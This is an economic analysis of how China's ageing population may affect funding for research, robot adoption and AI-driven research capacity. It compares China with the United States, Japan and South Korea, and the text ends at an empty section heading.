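The state tries to fill this gap. The IMF estimates that China's industrial policy, including subsidies, tax breaks, cheap loans and cheap land, cost about 4 percent of GDP in 2023. European Union governments spent about 1.5 percent of GDP on state aid in 2022. Semiconductors and computer hardware are among the Chinese industries that receive the most cash for their size. Chinese officials consider the 4 percent estimate too high because it relies on listed companies, which get more help than others. The IMF also estimates that these policies make GDP about 2 percent smaller by steering money and workers to less productive uses.

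Government guidance funds buy shares in companies, often alongside private investors, and the IMF leaves them out of the 4 percent. The largest for chips, the Big Fund, raised 344 billion yuan for its third round in 2024, a third of it from six state-owned banks. Ordinary deposits can therefore indirectly pay for chip plants, but the banks and the deposit insurer take on risks that a private venture fund's rich clients would normally bear. The government has also set up a national venture capital fund, meant to draw in close to 1 trillion yuan from local governments and private investors over its life.

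State investors have tended to be cautious because officials may be held responsible for losing public money. Many Chinese venture contracts require the company, and often the founder personally, to buy back the investor's shares with interest if the company misses a target, such as listing on a stock exchange by an agreed date. The investment then works much like a loan. Founders who risk losing their homes will probably choose safer projects than frontier research. In January 2025 the central government told officials not to judge government funds by the loss on a single project or in a single year, which should make local officials less cautious if they believe it.

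Stock exchanges give investors another way to get their money back, and Beijing has made listing easier for companies developing technologies it favours. The chip designer Moore Threads raised 8 billion yuan in Shanghai in December 2025. The AI companies Zhipu and MiniMax each raised more than $500 million in Hong Kong the following month. Listing moves the risk to ordinary shareholders, who can lose heavily in companies that have yet to make a profit. The IMF advises the government to stop intervening in the stock market except to prevent a crisis, because intervention distorts prices, which makes it harder to tell which companies deserve money.

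Local governments have supplied much of the money for guidance funds, and ageing threatens their finances more directly than it threatens national saving. Their income from selling land fell from 2.4 percent of GDP in 2020 to 0.7 percent in 2025, and demand for new flats will stay low because there will be fewer young families. They also pay for most social services, whose costs will rise.

Pension funds could provide some of the missing capital, since they hold savings for decades and can spread the risk over many companies. In the United States they are among the main backers of venture capital. But Chinese company pension funds held just over 3 trillion yuan in 2024, only about 2 percent of GDP, and most public pension contributions go to current retirees. Building larger funds would take years of extra saving by workers, and the largest cohorts will mostly have retired by the late 2030s.

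## What slower growth and pensions would do to research budgets

Research budgets come mostly out of each year's income, from company revenues and taxes, so they depend more on economic growth than on household saving. The arithmetic is simple:

research spending = research intensity × GDP

Ageing can slow GDP growth by shrinking the workforce. It can also hold down the share of GDP spent on research, because pensions and care for the old draw on the same taxes that fund laboratories.

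### What China and the United States spend now

China spent 3.93 trillion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 2.80 percent of GDP, according to Xinhua's *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026). That share passed the OECD average of 2.72 percent for the first time. In 2020 China spent 2.44 trillion yuan, or 2.36 percent of GDP, according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026). Spending grew by a factor of 1.61 in five years. R&D's share of GDP grew by a factor of 1.19 and GDP, in current prices, by a factor of 1.36, so economic growth accounted for nearly two-thirds of the increase.

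Most of the growth in China's research spending now goes toward employing more people. The National Bureau of Statistics of China puts spending in 2025 at 487,000 yuan per full-time research worker, including technicians and support staff. That was 1.5 percent more than in 2024, while the number of workers grew by about 6.6 percent, to roughly 8 million. When the supply of graduates shrinks in the 2040s, employers will probably have to pay more for each recruit, and the same budget will buy less research.

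The United States spent an estimated $993 billion on R&D in 2024, about 3.4 percent of its GDP, according to NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*. Whether China spent more depends on how one converts yuan into dollars. The OECD (2026) reported in March that China had overtaken the United States in 2024 at purchasing power parity, with $1.028 trillion against $1.009 trillion, according to figures quoted by AAU, an association of American research universities. At market exchange rates, China spent only about half as much as the United States.

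| How to convert China's 2024 spending | Yuan per dollar | China as a share of the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rate | 7.1 | about 50% |
| Purchasing power, 2024 estimate | 3.5 | 102% |
| Purchasing power, 2020 rate | 4 | 90–95% |

The exchange rate reflects trade and flows of money between countries. Purchasing power parity compares the prices of everything each country produces, including rents, meals and haircuts, which are much cheaper in China. The OECD prefers purchasing power parity for comparing countries because exchange rates fluctuate, but warns that statisticians designed it for GDP as a whole and may revise it substantially.

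The better exchange rate for comparing research spending depends on what laboratories buy. A Chinese engineer's salary buys more at Chinese prices than its dollar value would buy in America, while an imported microscope or AI chip costs about the same in dollars everywhere. If China spent half its research money at local prices and half at world prices, its 2024 total would equal about three-quarters of the American total. For AI, where computing equipment takes a large share of the budget, the market exchange rate is probably the better guide.

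China also devotes a smaller share of its research spending to basic research, which seeks new knowledge without a particular use in mind. The share was 7.2 percent in China in 2025 and 14.6 percent in the United States in 2024. Even at purchasing power parity, China spent only about half as much on basic research as the United States in 2024. The gap is closing, since Chinese spending on basic research grew by 13.3 percent in 2025.

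### What the growth forecasts assume

Beijing's figure of about 4.2 percent a year is the growth it needs to meet its goals, and actual growth may differ. An official study guide sets a 2035 goal of about $20,000 in GDP per person, twice the 2020 level, according to the South China Morning Post. The guide assumes that the population will shrink by 0.2 percent a year, so GDP must grow by an average of 4.17 percent a year. The figure used to be 4.8 percent, and Rhodium Group attributes the cut partly to the falling population. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 46/2025* (2025) calls even the lower figure "extremely ambitious".

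A target for GDP per person becomes easier to reach as the population falls. If the population shrank by 0.4 percent a year, close to Rhodium Group's projection, GDP growth of a little under 4 percent a year would be enough to meet it. This would not help research budgets, which depend on total GDP.

Muir, Novta and Oeking (2024), in *China's Path to Sustainable and Balanced Growth*, an IMF working paper, estimate what China can achieve. They add up four sources of growth:

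GDP growth = productivity growth + 0.4 × growth in capital + 0.6 × growth in the number of workers + 0.6 × growth in workers' skills

Without major reform, China's economy is expected to grow about 3.8 percent a year from 2025 to 2030 and 2.8 percent a year from 2031 to 2040. Reforms that raise productivity and shift the economy towards consumption could lift average growth to 4.3 percent a year from 2025 to 2040.

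| Estimate | Period | Growth per year | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing's requirement | 2026–35 | 4.2% | Output per person must double from its 2020 level |
| IMF review | 2026–30 | 4.5%, falling to 3.4% | No major reform |
| Zang | 2026 and the next few years | 3.5–4.0% | Ageing and strained local budgets |
| Muir and colleagues | 2031–40 | 2.8% | Current trends continue |
| Muir and colleagues, with reform | 2025–40 | 4.3% | Productivity grows faster |

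The formula gives a rough estimate of how much of the slowdown comes from population. The population aged 16 to 59 will shrink by about 0.8 percent a year until 2035 and 1.5 percent a year after that. Multiplying these rates by 0.6 gives a loss of about 0.5 percentage points of annual growth until 2035 and 0.9 points after that. If firms also invest less because they have fewer workers to equip, the loss will be larger, up to the full rate at which this population shrinks. Better schooling and later retirement will offset some of the loss.

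Ageing accounts for much of the slowdown but little of the disagreement between forecasters, who mostly accept the same workforce figures. If births halved or doubled from now on, average growth over the next twenty years would change by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Muir and colleagues estimate that reform would add about 1.1 points a year. According to Global Times, Nigel Clarke, the IMF's deputy managing director, gave a similar figure and said that reform could make GDP close to 20 percent larger by 2040.

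Zang names rapid ageing as the root cause of slower growth in 2026. That probably overstates the current effect of ageing, since the population aged 15 to 64 is nearly level this year. The IMF expects growth of 4.5 percent in 2026, down from 5 percent, and attributes the fall mainly to tariffs and uncertainty about trade.

Long-range comparisons with the United States depend even more on productivity. In 2022 Roland Rajah and Alyssa Leng of the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, projected that China's growth would slow to about 3 percent a year by 2030 and 2 percent by 2040. They projected that China's economy would become the world's largest at market exchange rates but never gain a meaningful lead, and that its people would remain much poorer than Americans. Weinberg also expects China's workforce to shrink a great deal, but pictures an economy twice the size of America's because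 productivity catches up most of the way. Rajah and Leng expect productivity growth to fade, as it did in other Asian economies that grew fast.

### Ten years of slower growth

If China's economy grows by 2.8 percent a year for ten years instead of the 4.2 percent that Beijing wants, GDP will be 1.32 times its starting level rather than 1.51 times, or about 13 percent smaller.

| After ten years, in 2025 prices | Growth of 4.2% | Growth of 2.8% |
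|---|---|---|
| GDP | 212 trillion yuan | 185 trillion yuan |
| Research spending at 2.8% of GDP | 5.9 trillion yuan | 5.2 trillion yuan |
| Intensity needed to spend 5.9 trillion yuan | 2.8% | 3.2% |

To spend as much on research as the faster economy, the slower one would have to raise research spending from 2.8 to 3.2 percent of GDP over ten years, or to 3.1 percent if it started from the 2024 level of 2.7 percent. China's share rose by 0.44 points in the five years to 2025, about as much as the example requires in ten. Even if the share stayed at 2.8 percent, the slower economy's research spending would be about a third higher after ten years than it is now.

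The example also exaggerates the likely shortfall by 2035, because few forecasters expect growth to fall to 2.8 percent immediately. If growth followed the IMF's path to 2030 and was 2.8 percent a year from then on, GDP in 2035 would be about 8 percent below Beijing's target. Spending a little over 3 percent of that GDP on R&D would make up the resulting shortfall in research funding.

The draft 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, calls for total research spending to grow by more than 7 percent a year, the same target as in the previous plan, according to LexisNexis' *China Unveils 20 Major Targets*. Actual growth under the previous plan averaged 10 percent. The target for research spending is firmer than the one for the economy that funds it, because the draft sets no fixed number for GDP growth over the five years.

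If research spending grows by 7 percent a year and GDP follows the IMF's forecast in current prices, research spending will reach about 3.1 percent of GDP in 2030. Keeping up 7 percent growth after that would be harder. With real GDP growth of 2.8 percent and inflation of 2 percent, research spending would be about 3.4 percent of GDP in 2035 and 4.2 percent in 2046. Only a few countries, including South Korea and Israel, now spend that large a share.

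American research spending grew by 7.6 percent a year in current dollars from 2014 to 2024, partly because of inflation. If that pace continued, the exchange rate did not change and China only just met its target, Chinese spending would fall slightly further behind American spending at market exchange rates.

But American spending may well slow. *China Overtakes the United States in R&D Investment* (Ostertag, 2026) links China's lead at purchasing power parity to slower growth in American research. The US government's research budget fell by 7.9 percent after inflation in 2025, according to the OECD, while Chinese state spending on science rose by 4.4 percent.

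### Pensions in the same budget

The government paid a record 2.9 trillion yuan into China's social security funds in 2025 to cover their shortfall, according to Rhodium Group. This was 10.1 percent of general budget spending and 2.1 percent of GDP. State spending on science and technology was less than half that, at 1.32 trillion yuan. The subsidy grew by about 300 billion yuan that year, while science spending grew by 56 billion.

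In 2024 the pension fund received 73 percent of the subsidy. If the subsidy rose only in step with the old-age dependency ratio, which should go from about 23 now to 36 in 2035, it would reach about 3.2 percent of GDP. That increase of 1.1 percent of GDP would exceed the 0.9 percent the state now spends on science. The actual increase could be larger, because pension spending will rise while fewer workers pay contributions. But the IMF estimates that later retirement will cut yearly pension spending by 1.8 percent of GDP by 2040, compared with no reform.

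The pressure is less urgent than the size of the subsidy suggests. The funds took in 1.5 trillion yuan more than they spent in 2025, so about half of the subsidy went into their reserves, which reached 16 trillion yuan. Without any subsidy they would have lost 1.4 trillion yuan, and Rhodium Group estimates that the reserves would then last about eleven years. Beijing could therefore slow the growth of the subsidy for some time without missing a pension payment, but this would use up money that the funds will need when the largest cohorts have retired.

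Zang argues that Beijing can pursue any two of its three aims, higher productivity, better welfare and more births, but cannot sustain all three. Support for births hardly competes for money yet, because the child benefit costs only about a thirtieth as much as the social security subsidy. If research spending has to give way, it will be to pensions and health care.

### Debt, and who pays for state science

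Borrowing could postpone the choice between pensions and research. China's government debt was 68.7 percent of GDP in 2024 by the official measure and 117 percent by the IMF's, which includes local government financing vehicles, companies that local governments set up to borrow for roads, housing and other projects. Beijing recognised 14.3 trillion yuan of such borrowing as "hidden debt" at the end of 2023 and is replacing 10 trillion yuan of it with official bonds at lower interest. The IMF estimates that the vehicles owe about four times the official figure.

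The IMF calculates that the government would eventually have to improve its yearly balance by about 7 percent of GDP to stop debt rising, though the IMF advises waiting until prices stop falling. It recommends less investment outside the official budget, higher taxes, changes to social security and a smaller industrial policy. It does not list research among the things to cut, but chip makers are among the main beneficiaries of industrial policy, so shrinking that policy could still slow frontier technology.

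China has some room to delay, because plentiful domestic savings let the government borrow cheaply and the IMF rates the risk of a debt crisis as moderate. But the IMF expects debt to reach 163 percent of GDP in 2034. At that level, each extra percentage point on the average interest rate would eventually cost about 1.6 percent of GDP a year, nearly twice what the state now spends on science.

Local governments pay for 66 percent of state science spending, and the collapse in land sales has left their finances much weaker than the central government's. Zang expects many of them to struggle to fund pensions, elder care and family programmes at the same time. A poor province that has to choose will probably protect pensions over research grants, since people notice a late pension much sooner than a cancelled grant.

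The damage to research would be smaller than the local share suggests, because research is concentrated in rich places. Six provinces and cities (Guangdong, Jiangsu, Beijing, Zhejiang, Shandong and Shanghai) account for 58 percent of the country's research spending. Beijing spends 7.1 percent of its GDP on research, and Shanghai 4.55 percent. Young people still move to some of these places. Zhejiang had more deaths than births in 2024 but gained about 450,000 people through migration, according to Rhodium Group. These newcomers pay taxes and pension contributions. Provinces that lose young workers will face the most pressure on their budgets, and they do relatively little research.

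### Why companies matter more than the state

Chinese companies carried out 77.4 percent of the country's research in 2025, state research institutes 11.6 percent and universities 8.7 percent. These shares show who does the research, which can differ from who pays for it. Subtracting state science spending from total research spending would not show how much companies pay from their own funds, because some state spending goes to companies and some covers things other than research and development.

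Company research depends on sales and profits, and pensions affect it only indirectly, for example through the tax system. Chinese companies can deduct twice what they spend on research from their taxable profit. At normal tax rates of 15 to 25 percent, the extra deduction is worth 15 to 25 fen for each yuan of research, so a government short of money could save a good deal by reducing it.

Higher pension contributions could also strain research budgets. Employers now pay 16 percent of wages into the urban pension system. Returning to the 20 percent that many paid before 2019 would raise staff costs by nearly 4 percent. If half of company research spending is pay, research would cost companies about 60 billion yuan more a year, or 2 percent. That is much less than a single year's growth in company research spending.

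Weak profits are a more immediate threat. Company research spending grew by 7.7 percent in 2025, while the profits of larger industrial firms grew by only 0.6 percent, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China. Research spending cannot outgrow profits forever. But the profits of high-tech manufacturers rose by 13.3 percent, so the firms closest to frontier technology can better afford to spend more on research. Some also earn money abroad. Chinese drug developers signed deals worth more than $130 billion in 2025 to license their medicines, according to the State Council of China, though such deals usually pay most of the money only if the drugs succeed.

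ITIF (2026) compared the largest spenders and found that, relative to the size of each economy, American companies invested more than Chinese ones in eight of nine advanced industries in 2014. By 2024, American companies had lost the lead in four. China's working-age population shrank throughout that decade.

### Research budgets in Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea aged before China did, and neither reduced the share of its economy that it spends on research.

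| | People aged 65 and over, 2000 | 2024 | Research intensity, 2000 | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 17% | 29% | 2.9% | 3.4% |
| South Korea | 7% | 19% | 2.1% | 5.1% |
| China | 7% | 16% | 0.9% | 2.8% |

Japan's share of world research spending nevertheless fell by 7.2 percentage points between 2000 and 2024, while China's rose by more than 23, according to estimates by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. Higher research intensity could not make up for an economy that grew by well under 1 percent a year while others grew much faster. The American share fell by 9.7 points even though the United States aged more slowly, so much of Japan's loss reflects the rise of China and other newcomers.

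South Korea shows that research intensity can rise very far while a country ages. Its research spending grew by more than 5 percent after inflation in 2024, according to the OECD, even though the government cut its own research budget by more than a tenth that year. Electronics companies that sell worldwide, such as Samsung and SK Hynix, do much of the research, and their budgets depend far more on world demand for chips than on the number of Korean workers. China has similar companies in batteries, cars and telecoms equipment, but its AI and chip companies rely more on the home market, partly because of foreign restrictions.

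South Korea is a limited guide to China because its working-age population peaked only around 2019, after most of the rise in its research intensity. Japan's working-age population peaked in the mid-1990s, and its experience since then is closer to what China faces in the 2030s and 2040s.

In Japan, budget pressure fell on universities. From 2004 the government cut the basic grants of national universities by about 1 percent a year for roughly a decade, while social security costs kept rising. The universities replaced many permanent posts with short contracts, and fewer Japanese students chose doctorates. Companies kept spending on research, so the damage to universities was not visible in the national total.

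China could follow the same path even if its total research spending keeps growing. Universities and state institutes do only a fifth of its research, but they do most of its basic research and train its scientists. University research spending rose by 11.1 percent in 2025, faster than company spending. To avoid that path, the state would have to sustain this growth through the years when its pension costs grow fastest.

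## Whether AI and robots can replace missing workers and researchers

China could manage with fewer people in the 2040s if machines did more of the work in its factories and laboratories. Factories have been automating for decades, and economists have measured how much ageing speeds this up. AI has done substantial research work for only a few years, and most of the evidence about that work comes from American AI companies.

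### Why ageing countries buy more robots

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing leads firms to automate. Workers up to their mid-fifties do most of the manual work on production lines, which takes strength and dexterity, while older workers tend to do service and support jobs. As a population ages, production workers become scarce and their wages rise. In the model, a firm replaces people with machines when

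W ÷ A > P

A firm saves money by replacing workers with machines when the machines needed to match one worker cost less per year than that worker's wage. Suppose two machines do the work of one person and each costs 70,000 yuan a year, or 140,000 yuan for both. At a wage of 120,000 yuan, the firm keeps its workers. If a shortage pushes the wage up to 150,000 yuan, the firm buys the machines. It would also buy them at the old wage if the yearly cost of each fell below 60,000 yuan.

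Acemoglu and Restrepo tested whether countries that age faster adopt more robots, using data on robots per thousand industrial workers from 1993 to 2014. They measured ageing by the ratio of people over 56 to people aged 21 to 55. A 10-percentage-point rise in this ratio was associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of 3 over the period. Ageing alone explained about 35 percent of the differences in robot adoption between countries.

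Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates of how ageing affects robot adoption barely changed when they predicted each country's ageing from its past birth rates. Robots might influence migration, and therefore ageing, but they cannot have influenced past births. Ageing had no effect on purchases of computers or hand-operated machine tools, which help workers rather than replace them. Countries that aged faster also exported and patented more automation equipment.

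China's ratio was about 60 older people per 100 in 2025 and will be a little over 100 in 2046, judging by the census and official birth figures. At the estimated rate, that increase would add about 7 robots per thousand industrial workers. China has roughly 210 million such workers, so it would add about 1.5 million robots, or some four years of installations at the present pace. This estimate is rough because twenty years of such rapid ageing is well outside the range of the data. China is already buying robots much faster than ageing alone would explain, probably mostly because of cheap domestic machines, subsidies and the growth of its electronics and car industries.

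### China's robots

Chinese factories installed 354,000 industrial robots in 2025, almost 60,000 more than in any earlier year, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | about 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
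| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |

China accounted for 59 percent of the robots bought worldwide. Japan, Germany and South Korea are all ageing quickly, yet they bought fewer robots than the year before. Ageing raises demand for robots over decades, but orders in any one year depend more on how much factories invest.

Electronics makers installed 96,400 of China's new robots, car makers 78,900 and metal and machinery firms 78,700, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Chinese suppliers sold 55 percent of the total, so a foreign embargo would slow automation but not stop it. The federation expects the Chinese market to grow by 5 to 10 percent a year until 2029, partly because of labour shortages. China's statistics bureau counted 773,000 industrial robots produced in 2025, more than twice the number installed, because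 its figure includes exports and probably simpler machines.

Estimates of China's robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 factory workers, depend on how many workers are counted. The International Federation of Robotics put it at 470 for 2023, third in the world and ahead of Germany. But China had about 1.76 million robots that year, so the figure implies only 37 million factory workers, and China has more than 100 million. Counting all of them gives a density below 200. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) no longer ranks China in the top three. China has been adding robots much faster than Germany, so its ranking probably fell because more of its workers were counted. If so, Chinese factories have far more left to automate than the older ranking suggested.

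Robots so far replace only a small part of the workforce China is losing. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that each robot replaced about 3.3 workers in American labour markets. China's stock of industrial robots grew by roughly 300,000 in 2025, after subtracting those that wore out. At the American rate, the additional robots would replace about a million workers, while the working-age population fell by 6.6 million. The American estimate may not apply to China, and software and ordinary machines also save labour. But the annual increase in industrial robots would need to be several times larger to close the gap by itself.

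The robots also don't do the care work that an ageing country needs most. Acemoglu and Restrepo studied manufacturing and found no comparable push to automate services, where older people work in their model. Washing, feeding and lifting frail people in their own homes is much harder for a machine than welding a car door, so China could automate most of its factories and still be short of carers.

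### Humanoid robots and the plan for AI

Beijing hopes that humanoid robots will eventually do such work. In 2023 the industry ministry called for mass production by 2025 and a world-class industry by 2027. In 2025 companies worldwide shipped roughly 13,000 humanoids, most of them Chinese, which is less than 4 percent of the number of ordinary industrial robots China installed. Many of the humanoids went to laboratories, schools and shows. In November 2025 the planning agency warned of a bubble, because more than 150 Chinese companies were making similar machines.

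The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which covers the whole economy, aims for more than 70 percent use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Officials can meet these targets by counting any phone with an AI assistant, so the targets are a poor guide to how much labour AI will save. According to the robotics federation, the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030 puts more weight on AI that controls physical machines. This suits China, which has more factories to test such systems in than any other country.

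### How much research AI can already do

METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models now reach up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. The best models reached about an hour in March 2025, and the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

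The time-horizon scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so early progress looks more impressive than it was. The criticism affects recent progress less, because all of it has been above 30 minutes, where longer tasks are steadily harder for AI.

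AI also writes most of the code at the leading American laboratories. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in October 2025 that it wrote 90 percent of the code in most of the company's teams. Research speeds up less than coding does, because researchers also read, plan, argue and wait for results. Kwa, a researcher at METR, examines how such work limits the gain. If coding took half of a project's time, making it ten times faster would make the whole project about 1.8 times faster, and even making it instant would only double the project's speed.

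Choosing experiments is part of the remaining work. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this skill separately in *TasteVal*. The AI model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each run had 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The eight tasks included choosing training data and fine-tuning models. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to attempt the same tasks without AI help in designing experiments, and used the best human result on each task as the standard.

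Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the experts (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.4), so it would need about 17 hours of chip time to match what an expert achieved in 40. The run also cost about a thirtieth as much. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of the final results, ignoring computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, and that pace has not sped up. Models are therefore improving faster at matching experts with less computing time than at surpassing them. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick, clear feedback, which much research lacks.

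All of this already speeds up AI development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on the company's internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress there was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the increase to AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check that analysis, which matters most for countries with less computing power.

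In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning that a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human team without AI. That would be about seventeen years before the number of new Chinese doctorates starts to fall, so AI researchers would arrive before the shortage even if they came a decade later than forecast.

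### Where AI researchers still fall short

In other tests, experienced people remain better than models at deciding what is worth studying. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Human researchers matched those preferences 77 percent of the time and Claude Fable 5 matched them 60 percent of the time, while guessing would give 50 percent. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature available in 2025. The proposals matched the broad directions that researchers took in 2026 but were far behind in their concrete approaches. Both tests may penalize originality, because they score models by agreement with human choices.

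METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI and judged none of the results useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own daily work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, could fully automate AI research.

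### Whether people or computing power set the limit

A laboratory can run as many copies of an AI researcher as its computers allow. In Jones's formula for the growth of ideas, research effort would then depend on computing power as well as people, so a country could increase its research effort by buying chips. The benefit would depend on how easily AI can replace scarce experts.

The table compares four possibilities. L is the number of expert researchers and C is the computing power for AI research, both set to 1 today. In the first column of results, a country keeps all its experts and gets 100 times as much computing power. In the next, it also gets 100 times as much computing power but has a fifth fewer experts. In the last, it keeps all its experts but gets only 20 times as much computing power.

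| How AI and experts combine | Research effort | C = 100, L = 1 | C = 100, L = 0.8 | C = 20, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do everything experts do | (L + C) ÷ 2 | 50.5 | 50.4 | 10.5 |
| AI replaces experts fairly easily | √(L × C) | 10 | 8.9 | 4.5 |
| AI replaces experts with difficulty | 2LC ÷ (L + C) | 1.98 | 1.59 | 1.90 |
| Experts set the pace | the smaller of L and C | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

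If AI can do everything, losing a fifth of the experts makes almost no difference, while having only a fifth of the computing power cuts research effort by about 80 percent. If the number of experts limits research, losing a fifth of them cuts research effort by 20 percent, and the shortage of computing power has no effect. Concerns about China's population and its chip supply therefore apply to largely different scenarios, although both shortages do some harm in the second row.

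On present evidence, coding and choosing experiments belong nearer the top of the table, and choosing research problems nearer the bottom. Researchers' productivity already depends on which model they have. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight. A Chinese engineer whose model is some months behind might lose time in the same way.

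### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing power in the world's known large AI clusters and China about 15 percent, or about a fifth of the US share. The estimate misses many clusters, and Chinese companies can also rent computers abroad.

The gap comes mainly from chips. Washington has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026 it began to consider licences for the H200, an Nvidia chip that was already a generation old. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest chip patterns, to sell those machines to China, so Chinese plants use older ones that need more steps and produce more defective chips. An American official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells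 millions.

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, where data centres often wait years for a grid connection. In 2024 it added over 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, roughly eight times as much as America did, though much of that is solar, which produces nothing at night. Plentiful power helps make up for China's weaker chips. Huawei's largest AI system of 2025 did about 1.7 times as much computing as Nvidia's equivalent but used almost four times as much electricity. China can accept that inefficiency because its power is cheap, as long as it can make enough chips.

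AI that chooses experiments well can partly make up for the chip shortage. Jaffe and Sherburn treat skill at choosing experiments as a multiplier on computing power, so a laboratory that doubled its skill would reach the same result in half the time on the same hardware. But the models that have done this best so far are American. The three Chinese models of the 20 tested were not at the frontier when they were released, and Anthropic does not sell to Chinese-owned companies.

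China also needs engineers to make more chips, and the number of new graduates for these jobs will roughly halve between the late 2030s and 2046. If China closes the gap in chips before then, AI could do much of the work of the missing engineers. Otherwise, it will have to expand its chip plants with fewer recruits.

### Rivals have the same tools

Automation makes up for ageing at home, but it helps China compete only if China automates more than its rivals. Eberstadt answered hopes for AI by arguing that the United States can adopt it too, without losing as many people. This argument is weak for factories at present, because China installs nine times as many robots as the United States, but strong for AI research, because American companies have better models and more chips.

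The same delay also leaves a follower further behind when the leader speeds up. If American progress has doubled in speed, a model six months behind now trails by as much as a model a year behind did before. But followers can speed up too, because they can study the leader's published methods and train on the output of its public models. Chinese companies release many of their best models for anyone to use, so their advances also help their rivals.

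Ageing could give a country an advantage in automation by increasing its need for it. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that rapidly ageing countries invent and export automation equipment as well as buying it. Germany, Japan and South Korea became leaders in industrial robots this way. China has a growing shortage of production workers and the largest market for robots, so its firms have good reason to lead in factory automation. The same pressure does not apply to AI models, because China has plenty of young programmers and no stronger incentive than America to replace them.

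### Experiments that take time

Even a very good AI researcher could not speed up research on physical things much, because it would spend most of its time waiting for results. A silicon wafer spends about three months in an advanced chip plant, so an engineer who changes an early step may wait that long to see the effect on finished chips. Human trials of a new drug usually take more than five years.

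AI can reduce the number of experiments needed by choosing them better, and a country can get more results per round by running many at once. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a faster cycle is better than running more at once, because it gives researchers more chances to learn from one experiment before designing the next. China's advantage is in the number of experiments it can run at once, because it has many factories and large hospitals. An older population would also make it easier to find patients for trials of cancer and dementia treatments.

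Slow experiments weaken the claim that AI will make population irrelevant, but they do not make a shortage of researchers worse. If a chip process can be tested only four times a year, 800 engineers may learn nearly as much from the tests as 1,000 would.

### Counting people and AI together

A single measure of people and the tools they work with would make such comparisons easier. In August 2026 Shin (2026), in *Beyond headcount and human capital*, proposed one called the effective cognitive population:

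effective cognitive population = N × H × (1 + A × C)

The effective cognitive population is N × H × (1 + A × C), where N is the number of people and H is their expected productivity as a share of its full potential, taken from a World Bank index of health, schooling and work. A measures digital infrastructure and innovation, and C measures regulation and ethics, both on a scale from 0 to 1 from an IMF index of AI readiness. A country of 100 million people with H at 0.37, A at 0.7 and C at 0.6 would have an effective cognitive population of 100 × 0.37 × 1.42, or about 52.5 million.

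Shin found that the measure explained 88.2 percent of the differences in total output among 144 countries in 2024, compared with 84.9 percent for population adjusted for human capital alone. The human capital adjustment caused most of the large changes in countries' rankings, and AI readiness added little.

To make up for the expected fall in China's working-age population by 2046, the rest of the formula would have to rise by 27 percent. If health and schooling did not improve, and A and C both started at 0.6, they would each have to reach about 0.85. Shin warns against using the measure to forecast the effects of population decline, so this calculation only illustrates how the formula behaves.

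The measure has several weaknesses for judging frontier technology. It multiplies the number of people by conditions for using AI, and does not count AI systems themselves. In this measure, AI can at most double what people do, so a laboratory with 10 people and a million AI researchers would count for no more than 20 people. Shin chose that limit rather than estimating it from data. Multiplying A by C assumes that good infrastructure is worth little without good regulation, but the data did not support this combined effect. Rich countries also tend to score well on AI readiness because they are rich, so a close match with output is partly circular. A better measure for this purpose would count computing power directly, alongside the number of researchers.

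### Graduates without jobs

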